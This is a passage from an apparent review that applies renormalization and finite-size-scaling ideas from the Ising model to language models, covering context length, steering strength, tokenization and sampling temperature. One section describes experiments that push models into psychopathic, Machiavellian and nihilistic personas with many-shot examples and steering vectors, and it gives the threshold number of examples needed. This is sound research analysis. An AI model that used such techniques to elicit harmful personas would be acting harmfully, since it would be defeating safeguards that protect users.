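*Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023) notes that moving the bonds in d dimensions multiplies K by 2<sup>d−1</sup>. For d = 1 the factor is 1, which gives the rule for the chain. On the grid, each step multiplies a small difference in K by 2 tanh 4K, which can exceed 1. Each spin on the grid has more neighbours than in the chain, and the extra bonds can make up for the loss of correlation with distance.

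The rule has a fixed point at K* ≈ 0.305, between the fixed points at zero and infinity. The table shows two grids, one starting just below K* and the other just above.

| Steps | Spacing of the remaining spins | Coupling, starting from 0.30 | Coupling, starting from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.096 | 0.745 |
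| 10 | 1,024 | 0.005 | 1.943 |

The two grids are hard to tell apart for the first few steps. By the tenth step, the blocks in one grid are nearly independent, while those in the other almost always agree with their neighbours.

The Migdal–Kadanoff approximation gets the pattern right but the numbers only roughly. The exact critical coupling of the square grid is 0.4407, so couplings of 0.30 and 0.31 are both in the disordered phase there. The approximation multiplies a small deviation from K* by 1.68 each time the spacing doubles. This corresponds to y ≈ 0.75 in the notation of the first section, while the exact value is 1.

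*The Merged Potts-Clock Model* (2023) explains that Migdal–Kadanoff recursions are exact on hierarchical lattices, which are built by repeatedly replacing each bond with a small cluster of bonds. So 0.305 is the true critical coupling of a different system, one of these lattices. The critical coupling depends on how the spins are connected, so knowing it for one lattice does not give it for another.

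### A critical coupling and a crossover length

The table contains two thresholds. One is a coupling of 0.305. Grids end up ordered if they start above it and disordered if they start below it, regardless of the number of steps or the measure of order.

The other is in the number of steps, which depends on how "visibly different" is defined and where the grids start. If it means that the two couplings differ by more than 0.2, the grids become visibly different at the sixth step, when the remaining spins are 64 spacings apart. If the required difference is 0.5, this happens at the eighth step, at 256 spacings. With the 0.2 threshold, starting ten times closer to K*, at 0.3042 and 0.3052, delays it from the sixth step to the eleventh.

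The delay follows from the growth factor. A deviation that starts at |K − K*| reaches a visible size Δ after about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\big(\Delta/|K-K^*|\big)}{\ln 1.68}$$

steps. Starting ten times closer therefore costs ln 10 / ln 1.68 ≈ 4.4 more steps, and since the spacing doubles at every step, the length at which the grids part grows about 22-fold. Holovatch (2018), in *Introduction to renormalization*, uses the same argument to derive how the correlation length diverges. One coarse-grains until the deviation is of order one, and the length reached by then is proportional to |T − T<sub>c</sub>|<sup>−ν</sup>, with ν = 1/y.

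This length is a crossover length, the scale at which a system stops looking critical and starts to look ordered or disordered. The magnet itself does not change at that scale, but it may look different in blocks of 10 spacings than in blocks of 1,000, and its appearance changes smoothly for block sizes in between. On the exact square grid, the starting points 0.30 and 0.31 correspond to 0.436 and 0.446, where the correlation lengths are about 53 and 24 spacings.

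A threshold in a scale variable thus gives information about the control parameters. A crossover length of 53 lattice spacings shows that the magnet is near its critical coupling, and a length of 5,000 would show that it is much nearer. But the crossover length is not itself a critical value, because it changes with temperature and grows without bound as the temperature approaches T<sub>c</sub>.

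At the critical coupling there is no crossover length, so nothing should change with scale. Ueda uses this to locate the transition. He calculates an exponent that describes how correlations fade with distance and equals 1/8 at the critical point. At T<sub>c</sub> he obtains 1/8 from grids of every size, while at other temperatures the deviation from 1/8 grows with the grid. This method requires only modest grids, whereas he estimates that locating the transition from the magnetization typically takes thousands of sites.

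### What a field adds

An applied field is a second control parameter, with its own crossover length. In a strongly coupled chain, a block of b spins mostly points one way, so a field h acts on the block like a field of about bh on a single spin. *A Markov chain approach to renormalization group transformations* (2012) confirms this scaling near the chain's zero-temperature critical point, where keeping every b-th spin multiplies both a small field and the small amount of thermal disorder by b. The field becomes strong when bh reaches about 1, so its crossover length is roughly 1/h.

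Whether the field or the temperature decides the outcome depends on which length is shorter. The exact magnetization of a long chain is

$$m = \frac{\sinh h}{\sqrt{\sinh^2 h + e^{-4K}}}.$$

At K = 2 the correlation length ξ is 27 spacings. A field of 0.001 would need blocks of about 1,000 spacings to align the spins, but the chain loses its order over a much shorter distance, so the magnetization m is only 0.05. A field of 0.1 needs blocks of only about 10 spacings, and m is 0.98. Between these two fields, m follows an S-shaped curve in h. Cooling the chain makes the curve steeper because longer blocks respond together, but adding spins to a chain already much longer than ξ does not. A steep response to an applied field can therefore be a crossover rather than a phase transition.

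On the square grid at its critical temperature, blocks respond even more strongly. Borgs, Rakow and Kappler, in *The crossover from first to second-order finite-size scaling*, use the known exponents of the Ising model, which imply that the effect of a field at scale L grows as hL<sup>15/8</sup>. The field's crossover length is then proportional to h<sup>−8/15</sup>, so a field ten times weaker has a crossover length about 3.4 times greater. As block size increases in a fixed weak field, blocks go from pointing either way to almost always pointing with the field. This change is not a phase transition, and neither is the sixth step in the table, because the block size at which it happens depends on the strength of the field.

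### Finite-size scaling and data collapse

Experiments use systems of limited size, and a grid of L × L spins can't show correlations over distances greater than L. If the crossover length ξ is much larger than L, the grid looks critical even when it isn't.

The interference follows a rule, which coarse-graining explains. Suppose one keeps doubling the spacing on an L × L grid until a single block remains. By then a small deviation from the critical temperature has grown by a factor of L<sup>1/ν</sup>. Grids of different sizes therefore end up in the same state if they share the same value of (T − T<sub>c</sub>)L<sup>1/ν</sup>. This gives the finite-size scaling form for the magnetization,

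$$m(T,L) = L^{-\beta/\nu}\, f\big((T-T_c)\,L^{1/\nu}\big),$$

where m is the average size of the magnetization regardless of its direction. The exponent β describes how the magnetization of an infinite magnet vanishes, as (T<sub>c</sub> − T)<sup>β</sup>, and f is one function for all sizes. In the two-dimensional model β = 1/8 and ν = 1.

At T<sub>c</sub>, the magnetization should shrink slowly with size, by 29% from L = 16 to L = 256. The temperature range over which the magnetization falls should be proportional to L<sup>−1/ν</sup>, so in two dimensions, doubling L halves the range. This sharpening distinguishes a transition from a crossover.

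Data collapse tests the whole formula at once. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a course in quantum mechanics, sets it as an exercise in which students simulate several grid sizes, multiply each magnetization by L<sup>β/ν</sup>, and plot the result against L<sup>1/ν</sup> times the distance from T<sub>c</sub>. The curves fall onto one when the exponents and T<sub>c</sub> are right and spread apart otherwise, so the quality of the collapse can be used to estimate all three numbers.

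The method works well on some irregular systems. *Universality of continuous phase transitions on random Voronoi graphs* (2019) places spins at random points in a plane and connects those whose surrounding cells touch. The curves collapse flawlessly, even for small systems, when they are scaled with the exponents of the regular two-dimensional grid and a critical temperature estimated for the random graphs.

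A collapse judged by eye is weaker evidence about the exponents than it appears. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice $(\mathbb{Z}/L\mathbb{Z})^{3}$* (2026) fits the three-dimensional model this way and obtains ν ≈ 0.57 and β ≈ 0.28, where the accepted values are about 0.63 and 0.33. The paper attributes the error to the limited range of sizes and to corrections that the simple formula omits. The quality of the collapse also depends on T<sub>c</sub>, which the paper chooses to give the best visual overlap. Given errors this large in the Ising model, a collapse with three adjustable numbers and a few sizes proves little about a system whose exponents are unknown.

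A collapse doesn't even require a transition at a finite temperature. The chain has one too. When N and ξ are both large, the mean square magnetization of a chain of N spins is

$$\langle m^2\rangle = \frac{2\,(x-1+e^{-x})}{x^2}, \qquad x = \frac{N}{\xi},$$

so curves for all lengths coincide when plotted against N/ξ. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008) gives the intuition that a chain behaves like N/ξ independent pieces. As the chain cools, ⟨m²⟩ rises from 0.18 at x = 10 to 0.97 at x = 0.1, which looks like the onset of magnetization. For 1,000 spins, the rise takes place between K = 2.6 and K = 5.0. For a million spins, it takes place between K = 6.1 and K = 8.4. The curve has moved along the axis without getting any steeper.

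The same curves do get steeper as the system grows if they are plotted against temperature instead of K, because they are squeezed towards T = 0. Steeper curves alone therefore don't establish a transition at a finite temperature. The threshold must also settle at a finite value of K as the system grows, which it does in the grid. In the chain, every tenfold increase in length raises the threshold by another 1.15 in K, without limit.

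Borgs and colleagues show that little can be learned from a single small grid size. They study a grid whose spins take three values, −1, 0 and +1, where 0 and +1 mix freely, and which has the same critical temperature as the Ising model. On small grids the curves look much alike whether the coupling is above, at or below its critical value. They write that on a finite lattice "there can be no sharp distinction" between either kind of transition and a rapid crossover. The curves become distinguishable only once L exceeds a few correlation lengths. When each grid is rescaled by its correlation length ξ, the results fall on a single curve, with some deviation at the coupling where ξ is only 2.2 spacings.

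Size affects a first-order jump differently. Below the critical temperature, a finite grid in equilibrium spends part of its time in the up phase and part in the down phase, and a field h favours one over the other by a factor of e<sup>2Nm₀h</sup>, where m₀ is the magnetization of a single phase. For small fields the average is

$$m = m_0 \tanh(N m_0 h).$$

At K = 0.5, m₀ is 0.91. The magnetization reaches nine-tenths of m₀ at a field of about 0.016 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 0.00016 on a 100 × 100 grid. The range of fields over which the magnetization flips shrinks as 1/N, or L<sup>−2</sup>, even though the correlation length stays at 2.2 spacings. Long-range correlation is a sign of a continuous transition, so its absence doesn't rule out a first-order one.

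At the critical temperature, the width in h shrinks as L<sup>−15/8</sup> instead. From L = 10 to L = 100, it shrinks by a factor of 75 rather than 100, so distinguishing the two kinds of transition by this rate alone requires accurate data over a wide range of sizes.

In the Ising model, the magnetization jumps at h = 0 by symmetry. In the three-valued model, the phases are not mirror images, so one has to find the field at which they balance. One estimate is the field at which the susceptibility peaks, where the magnetization changes fastest with the field. At an inverse temperature of 0.45 on a 4 × 4 grid, Borgs and colleagues find this peak at −1.0629, while the exact transition is at −1.0694. A better estimate is the field at which the grid is equally likely to be in either phase, which is −1.0695 on the same grid. In a small system, the steepest point of the curve therefore differs slightly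 from the transition, and the choice of definition matters more when the two states are unlike each other.

### Hysteresis

All of this assumes that the magnet has time to reach equilibrium, which it often doesn't below the critical temperature. If the field changes slowly from negative to positive, the spins can stay down well after the up state has become more probable. When the field changes back, they can likewise stay up after it passes zero. The two paths form a loop, and this dependence on history is called hysteresis.

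*Computational Physics* (2015) includes a simple field sweep of a simulated Ising magnet. The field moves from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and each run starts from the previous arrangement of spins. At low temperature, the magnetization jumps at a nonzero field. Raising the temperature or simulating each step for longer narrows the hysteresis loop. The observed threshold therefore depends on the direction and speed of the sweep, while the equilibrium transition stays at h = 0. A sweep in only one direction puts the threshold in the wrong place, and the error can't be seen in a graph of that sweep.

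Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis*, measured how the area A of the loop depends on the sweep rate R. They simulated Ising models in two and three dimensions and tested five magnetic materials at frequencies from 50 to 3,000 Hz. Above a baseline area A₀, they found

$$A - A_0 \propto R^{1/3}\ \text{(slow sweeps)}, \qquad A - A_0 \propto R^{2/3}\ \text{(fast sweeps)}.$$

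Sweeping eight times faster doubles the excess area in the slow regime and quadruples it in the fast one. The regime changes at a sweep rate proportional to T/T<sub>c</sub>. Thermal fluctuations have time to push the magnet out of its old state early only if the sweep is slower than this.

The baseline A₀ is less certain than it may appear from the exponents. In equilibrium the magnetization depends only on the current temperature and field, so there should be no loop. Sun and colleagues set A₀ to the area at which the loop stops shrinking in their slowest simulations, though it may still close over a much longer time. For the experiments they extrapolate A₀, because the equipment could not sweep slowly enough. For the three-dimensional model they use A₀ = 0.145, while an earlier study assumed A₀ = 0 and obtained an exponent of 0.45.

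Sun and colleagues also found that the loops do not depend on the size of the grid. This is compatible with the 1/N sharpening above, which applies when the grid moves back and forth between its phases many times at each field. In a sweep, the grid instead stays in one phase until a fluctuation switches it to the other. So an experimenter who sweeps the field at several grid sizes and sees no sharpening can't conclude that the change is a crossover without also checking for hysteresis.

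Anything that responds slowly will show hysteresis under a fast sweep, whether or not it has a transition. Repeating the sweep more slowly helps separate the two cases. A lag due only to a short response time disappears once the sweep is slow compared with that time, whereas trapping in a metastable state can persist for far longer. *Complete universal scaling of first-order phase transitions in the two-dimensional Ising model* (2025) treats the sweep rate as setting a finite timescale, just as L sets a finite size, and collapses curves from different rates onto one. This requires adjusting the temperature and the coupling along with the rate in the simulations. Changing the rate alone gives a collapse over a much narrower range.

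## Context length and steering strength

A longer prompt can change three things, and researchers call all of them context length. If the added text consists of examples, the model has more evidence about which answers are wanted. The final question moves to a later position. And if the prompt outgrows the model's window, the longest stretch of text it can take in, the earliest part drops out. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, distinguish the last two by writing n for the number of tokens before the one being predicted and T for the length of the window. An experimenter can separate the effect of the evidence from the other two effects by replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length.

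The number of examples behaves like a control parameter, and the context window behaves like a scale variable. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from the persona experiment in the opening section, in which the experimenters also varied steering strength.

### Examples and steering in one equation

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The in-character answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always agreeing. They combined in-context examples with a steering vector at one layer, with a strength m between −10 and 10, and averaged the results for each combination over 100 random sequences of examples.

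Their explanation treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, the persona c and its absence c′. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt x,

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is a constant b, the model's starting bias. The second is the evidence in the prompt. Every example fits the persona, so if each counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier experiments had found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount N<sup>−α</sup>, which makes the evidence γN<sup>1−α</sup>.

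Steering enters through the assumption that the network represents the persona along a direction d in its activations, and that the log-odds depend linearly on how far an activation v extends along d. Replacing v with v + m·d then adds m|d|² to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Real steering vectors only approximate d, so Bigelow and colleagues fit the coefficient, a, to the data. The result is

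$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

and the probability of an answer in character is 1/(1 + e<sup>−log-odds</sup>). It passes 50% where the log-odds are zero, at

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, let γ = 1, α = 0.5, a = 2 and b = −6. Without steering or examples, the persona's probability is about 0.25%. The square root of N has to reach 6 to cancel the bias, so N* is 36. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 reduces the bias to −4 and lowers N* to 16, while m = −1 raises N* to 64. At m = 3 the bias is zero, so no examples are needed.

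Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, leaving a few neighbouring steering strengths out of each fit and predicting the behaviour there. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at r = 0.98, and the predicted and measured crossover points N* at r = 0.97. The probabilities were about as predictable in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98), Gemma-2-9B (0.97) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), but the crossover points were less predictable in Qwen (0.91). The 70B model took up a persona after only a few examples. The equation also worked when the task was to label financial sentences with the wrong sentiment (0.96), and somewhat less well for personas that the models already leaned towards (0.87).

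### A boundary that moves without sharpening

Bigelow and colleagues define the phase boundary as the points where the probability is 50% on a chart with axes m and N. Their equation predicts whether the probability changes more sharply across this boundary as N grows.

With the same constants, the persona's probability rises from 10% to 90% as m increases from −0.1 to 2.1 for 16 examples, from −1.1 to 1.1 for 36, and from −2.1 to 0.1 for 64. The midpoint shifts with the number of examples, N, but the width stays at 2.2 because it equals 4.4/a, which does not depend on N.

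In a magnet below its critical temperature, by contrast, the flip gets narrower as the number of spins grows, because the spins all respond together. The persona's flip would narrow in the same way only if the log-odds had a term in which N multiplies m, so that each added example made the model more sensitive to steering. The equation only adds the two. It describes a single spin in a field, whose probability of pointing up is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2h</sup>), with 2h equal to the log-odds. Steering, bias and examples all contribute to this field, and the "phase boundary" is the line where their contributions cancel. By the strict definition, the change across that line is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

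This conclusion depends on the equation being accurate. The correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence that the width is constant, because much of the chart lies on plateaus where the probability is near 0 or 1 and almost any S-shaped curve fits. Fitting *a* separately at each *N* would test this more directly. If *a* grew steadily with *N*, a phase transition would again be plausible.

The transition can look much more abrupt when N is swept instead of m. With b = −6 and no steering, the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 examples, a range wider than N*. With b = −60, N* is 3,600 and the same rise occurs between about 3,340 and 3,870 examples. On an axis that starts at zero, the probability stays near zero for over 3,000 examples and then rises sharply. On a logarithmic axis, a common choice for such plots, the curve for b = −60 is ten times steeper at its midpoint than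 the curve for b = −6.

Yet the second rise takes ten times as many examples, and each example near the midpoint adds a tenth as much to the log-odds. Evidence accumulates smoothly in both cases. A rise looks sudden when it is narrow compared with the distance to N*. A sharp threshold in the number of examples can therefore arise simply because the model started out strongly against the behaviour. This too is inferred from the equation, since a 128-example experiment could not measure a bias anywhere near as strong as −60.

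### How far steering resembles an applied field

Steering strength fits the definition of an applied field well. It changes the network's computation at a fixed prompt and pushes it towards one of its possible behaviours. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which the resemblance is exact. They use the common kind of steering vector, a difference between two average activations. If p(z) is the original probability of token z, their definitions imply that steering with strength m changes it to

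$$p_m(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\,m M(z)},$$

where M(z) measures how much likelier the token is after prompts that contain the target concept than after those that don't. An applied field reweights the states of a magnet in the same way.

A language model has many more than two states, so a single token need not follow an S-curve. Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 1%, 19% and 80% and have M equal to 2, 1 and 0. At m = 2 the probabilities are 20%, 51% and 29%, and at m = 4 they are 73%, 25% and 2%. The second token's probability rises and then falls because the first token overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens' probabilities rise and fall in this way, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. They found both patterns in eleven language models, with some exceptions where strong steering produced mostly punctuation.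 An experimenter who varies only the field and scores one word may therefore see the word appear at one threshold in m and disappear at another.

Steering also makes the model's predictions less accurate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the average prediction error rises as m² for small m, so doubling a small m roughly quadruples the added error. At extreme strengths, steering no longer resembles a field, because transformers normalize their activations, which keeps an activation's direction but resets its size. Once m·d is much larger than everything else in the activation, only its direction survives, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues saw something similar at large strengths, where the answers drifted towards 50% even after long runs of examples. The S-curve broke down beyond a strength of about 3 for the three "dark" personas and 1.5 for the two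 nihilistic ones, so a threshold found beyond those strengths marks damage to the model.

Steering can also fail at moderate strengths. In phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect on the personas. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their vector was a poor one. The last possibility is easy to check by comparing the differences between individual pairs of training activations, which are averaged to make the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when these differences point the same way.

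Even with a good direction, the same steering strength may affect different tokens and prompts differently. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) steers models from English to Chinese and finds that activations sit in basins, regions that later layers tend to return them to. Steering can stop short of the neighbouring basin or overshoot it, and choosing the strength separately for each token worked better than any fixed strength. A smooth S-curve averaged over many prompts could therefore hide sharper changes in single prompts, each at its own strength. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sequences, so their data don't rule this out.

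### Examples as accumulating evidence

In the equation, steering and examples both add to the log-odds, so one can substitute for the other. But each additional example adds less than the one before, so a steered model that has seen fewer examples gains more from new ones than an unsteered model at the same probability. With the constants above, a model with 16 examples and m = 1 is at 50%, as is an unsteered model with 36 examples. After another 16 examples, the steered model is at 84% and the unsteered model is at 77%.

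In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly models hold such matched beliefs. They gave nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters information about a biased coin, as a list of tosses, a summary of the counts, a stated probability or a steering vector, then showed each model the same new tosses. An ideal observer gives 64 past tosses the same weight as 64 new ones. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarized, and larger models came no closer to 64. When the models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 new tosses for both forms.

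A steering vector could make a model give the same answer as a list of coin tosses would, but in the two 8B models, 16 new tosses undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. This is hard to reconcile with a constant term a·m, which later evidence can outweigh but not remove. The result doesn't refute the persona equation, because coins and personas are different tasks. But it does show that the number of examples equivalent to a given steering strength, which the equation makes easy to calculate, may not hold once the context includes further evidence.

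The neutral passage also shows that the evidence in the tosses mattered, not the added length. The number of examples, N, is therefore a control parameter under the classification procedure set out earlier. If the system is the model answering a fixed question, adding examples changes its answer, and no change in a coupling compensates. As with dataset size, N could be a scale variable only if the system were the source of the examples, but safety experiments study the model.

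The number of examples is a good measure of this push only when the examples are similar and independent. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) derives how correlated examples in a linear-regression task perform like a smaller number of independent ones, and *Stories in Space* (2026) finds that the evidence in free text varies widely from passage to passage. A threshold of 36 examples is therefore specific to the set of examples used, and a more varied set might need fewer.

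The mechanism is also hard to infer from the shape of the curve. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of equation to a task that Park and colleagues had described in 2025 as having a sharp phase transition. The prompt is a random walk between 16 nouns arranged on a hidden grid or ring, and Llama-3.1-8B has to name a neighbour of the current noun. Its accuracy climbs steeply as the walk gets longer. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model infers the whole graph, while Andy Arditi argued in 2026 that the rise comes from attention heads that copy earlier word pairs.

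Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on both graphs and found that the threshold for the grid came later as the share of ring text rose. They treat this as evidence against copying, but having fewer grid steps per token would delay copying too. Better evidence is that, in an even mixture, the model's activations held both graphs in separate subspaces, and transplanting late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt favoured grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown. However, the researchers' measure of how closely activations follow the graph, where lower means closer, hardly changed (from 0.785 to 0.828) as the ring walk lengthened. They conclude that inference and copying work together. Either mechanism would produce an S-curve in N, with a threshold that depends on how fast evidence accumulates.

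### The window as a cutoff

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) study how the context window affects which correlations in a text a model can use. They answer this for an artificial language called the random hierarchy model, where the correlations can be calculated.

The model generates a sentence from the top of a tree down. One version has 32 symbols at each of four levels. It starts with a random symbol at the root and replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below, choosing at random among eight rules for that symbol. It then replaces each new symbol in the same way, and after three rounds in total it has eight symbols, which are the tokens of the sentence. A random draw fixes the rules in advance, with the constraint that no pair can come from two different parents. The grammar therefore uses only 256 of the 1,024 possible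 pairs at each level, and a reader who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the root. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) explains that without a constraint like this, random rules usually produce nearly independent tokens.

The task is to predict the last token from those before it. The token just before it has the same parent, so the two are strongly correlated. The next two tokens back share only a grandparent with the last token, and the four before those share only the root. Each level weakens the correlation by a factor of eight, the number of rules per symbol. Correlation falls with distance in steps, and the steps roughly follow a power law.

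A training set of P sentences blurs correlations by sampling noise of order 1/√P. A correlation eight times weaker therefore needs 64 times as much data before it stands out. Cagnetta and Wyart's formula for the number of sentences needed to detect correlations through level ℓ is

$$P_\ell = \frac{V q^{2\ell-1}}{1-q/V},$$

with V = 32 symbols and q = 8 rules. Together with their estimate of how many values the last token could still take, it gives:

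| Tokens visible before the last | Highest shared ancestor | Average number of candidates for the last token | Training sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 32 | none |
| 1 | parent | 8.7 | 340 |
| 3 | grandparent | 3.1 | 22,000 |
| 7 | root | 1.7 | 1.4 million |

The shorter of the table's two cutoffs, one set by the context window and the other by the amount of training data, limits how much context a model can use. A model with a seven-token window trained on 22,000 sentences can use only about three tokens. A model with a three-token window stops improving at about three candidates, however much data it gets. In Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments, the error of transformers fell in steps near the predicted training-set sizes, and models with shorter windows followed the first steps and then levelled off.

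Moving up the tree meets the full definition of coarse-graining. Replacing each pair of tokens with its parent turns the eight tokens into four symbols, which form a sentence in the same kind of grammar with one level fewer. These steps can be composed, and each discards the information about which of the eight rules the grammar used. Networks seem to learn this step. In convolutional networks, which process neighbouring inputs in groups, Cagnetta and Wyart changed the rule below a hidden symbol while keeping the symbol the same. Once the training set was larger than the threshold for that level, the deeper layers stopped responding to the change.

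They had no proof that training by gradient descent must find this solution. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) has since proved that deep convolutional networks can learn such grammars level by level when the task is to label sentences. The order varies between grammars. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on four-token sentences from a related model. The transformers learned dense grammars in stages, from the nearest dependencies outwards, but the schedule and speed depended on how sparse the rules were.

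Changing the window also leaves the language unchanged. The best prediction from the last three tokens is the best prediction from the last seven, averaged over the four hidden tokens. Such averages compose, lose information and preserve the statistics of the visible tokens exactly, so the window is a scale variable for the text. It sets the extent of the description, like the size of the patch a physicist chooses to look at in a large magnet. This is an inference from the definitions, but it fits the proposal of Greenspan and colleagues that context length is a candidate scale, if that means the window and not the number of examples.

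Whether the context window is a scale variable or a control parameter of the network depends on the experiment. Cagnetta and Wyart trained a separate model for each window length, so they compared different systems. Shortening the window of one trained model keeps its weights but changes its answers, which may not match the ideal averages. In that case, the window is a control parameter of the model, even though its thresholds reflect a scale in the text.

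The context length at which a measure levels off resembles the crossover length of a magnet, because it indicates how far correlations reach and depends on what is measured. *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024) tests a language model on 80 books with context windows of different lengths. The correlation dimension, which measures how complex the path of the model's predictions is, rises from about 4 with one word of context to about 6.5 beyond 16 words, then levels off. Other measures might still change at 500 words.

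### Correlations in real text

Real languages have no fixed tree, but their correlations also fade roughly as a power of distance. If correlations fall as r<sup>−β</sup> at distance r, they drop below the sampling noise at a distance proportional to P<sup>1/(2β)</sup>, where P is the size of the training set. Cagnetta and Wyart measured β ≈ 1.4 for Shakespeare's plays, treated as a string of characters, so ten times as much text extends the usable context by a factor of about 2.3. When they trained transformers with various context windows, the error levelled off where this rule predicted, and the error curves fell on a single curve when rescaled with the same exponent. Wikipedia articles gave a similar result.

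Cagnetta and colleagues extended the test to ordinary tokens, using Wikipedia and short children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured β = 0.88 for the stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia, so the usable context grows 3.7-fold and 3.4-fold, respectively, for each tenfold increase in data. They also found that the next token becomes more predictable as a power law in the number of preceding tokens, with an exponent of 0.325 for the stories. Dividing this by 2β gives 0.185, the exponent with which the model's overall error should fall as data increases. The trained models matched this prediction within the error bars, with no adjustable parameters.

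The agreement supports the view that a model's reach depends on its text and the amount of data, and only a little on the details of the network. But the usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while current models have windows of over 100,000. In Wikipedia the correlations followed a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so a formula fitted below that distance may fail above it. Architecture can also matter. On the random hierarchy model, convolutional networks can do better than the correlation rule allows, because they apply what they learn at one place in a sentence to every other place.

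How hard a token is to predict also depends on its position in the tree. In an eight-token sentence, the fourth token comes right after its sibling. The fifth starts the second half of the sentence and shares only the root with the four tokens before it, so it is harder to predict even though more context is visible. Averaging the error over positions hides this difference. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the random hierarchy model to calculate the lowest possible error at each position of a 32-token sentence. Researchers can compare a model's error with this minimum to separate the model's failures from unavoidable error at each position.

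### Tokenization as a scale

All these distances are measured in tokens, and the size of a token is a design choice. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, Berman and Stapleton (2026) compare the number of merges to the scale at which a physicist describes a system, with single characters as the finest scale.

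Berman and Stapleton tracked several statistics of a collection of film reviews as the merges accumulated. The token frequencies approached Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. The entropy per token, a measure of how varied the tokens are, rose steeply for the first several hundred merges and then slowly. They also trained small GPT-2 models at different depths of merging. A formula that assumes independent tokens and Zipf's law overestimated the entropy of the models' predictions about threefold after 100 merges, but was close after many merges. Attention between neighbouring tokens also weakened. They describe the end point as the linguistic counterpart of a flow to large scales.

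The links between neighbouring tokens weaken, as expected from coarse-graining, since removing spins from the Ising chain also leaves neighbours less correlated. Merges also compose, so 100 merges followed by 200 more give the same tokens as 300. But merging loses no information, because anyone can turn the tokens back into letters. When the program merges "t" and "h", the strong dependence between the two letters is now inside one token, so measurements between tokens no longer detect it. Berman and Stapleton offer renormalization as an analogy and do not derive couplings that change to keep predictions fixed. By the earlier definition, the number of merges is not a full scale variable, because changing it only changes the units of the text. For a network, which has to be retrained on the new tokens, it is a control parameter.

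Any threshold in context length measured in tokens depends on the tokenizer. If further merging halves the number of tokens in a text, a dependence that spanned 40 tokens spans 20, and a window of 1,000 tokens covers twice as much text. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore show different thresholds in tokens for the same passage, and counting characters instead may remove part of the difference.

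## Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature shares its name and its formula with the temperature of a magnet. The sampler divides each token's score z by T, so the odds between two tokens a and b are

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{(z_a-z_b)/T}.$$

Only differences in score affect the probabilities, and doubling T has the same effect as halving all of those differences. Doubling a magnet's temperature halves the coupling K and the field h in the same way. The match is exact for a single token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) identifies the formula with the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a body in equilibrium. The negative of the score corresponds to the energy.

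T is a control parameter because changing it changes the text that a model writes in response to a given prompt. T does not affect the weights or the scores for any given context, so the system it controls is the network together with its sampler.

### Tempering tokens and tempering texts

The analogy between sampling temperature and the temperature of a magnet does not hold for sequences longer than one token. Physical temperature acts on whole arrangements of spins, while the sampler applies T to each token separately, given the tokens already generated.

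Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, so the three complete texts have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Setting T = 0.5 squares probabilities and rescales them to add to 1. Doing this at each token raises the probability of A to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Doing it to whole texts instead gives squared probabilities of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which lowers the probability of A to 0.18/0.34, or 53%.

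As the temperature falls further, the token-wise sampler ends up always choosing A. Tempering whole texts instead concentrates probability on the most probable text, which begins with B. Under this rule, B becomes more probable than A once T falls below about 0.42.

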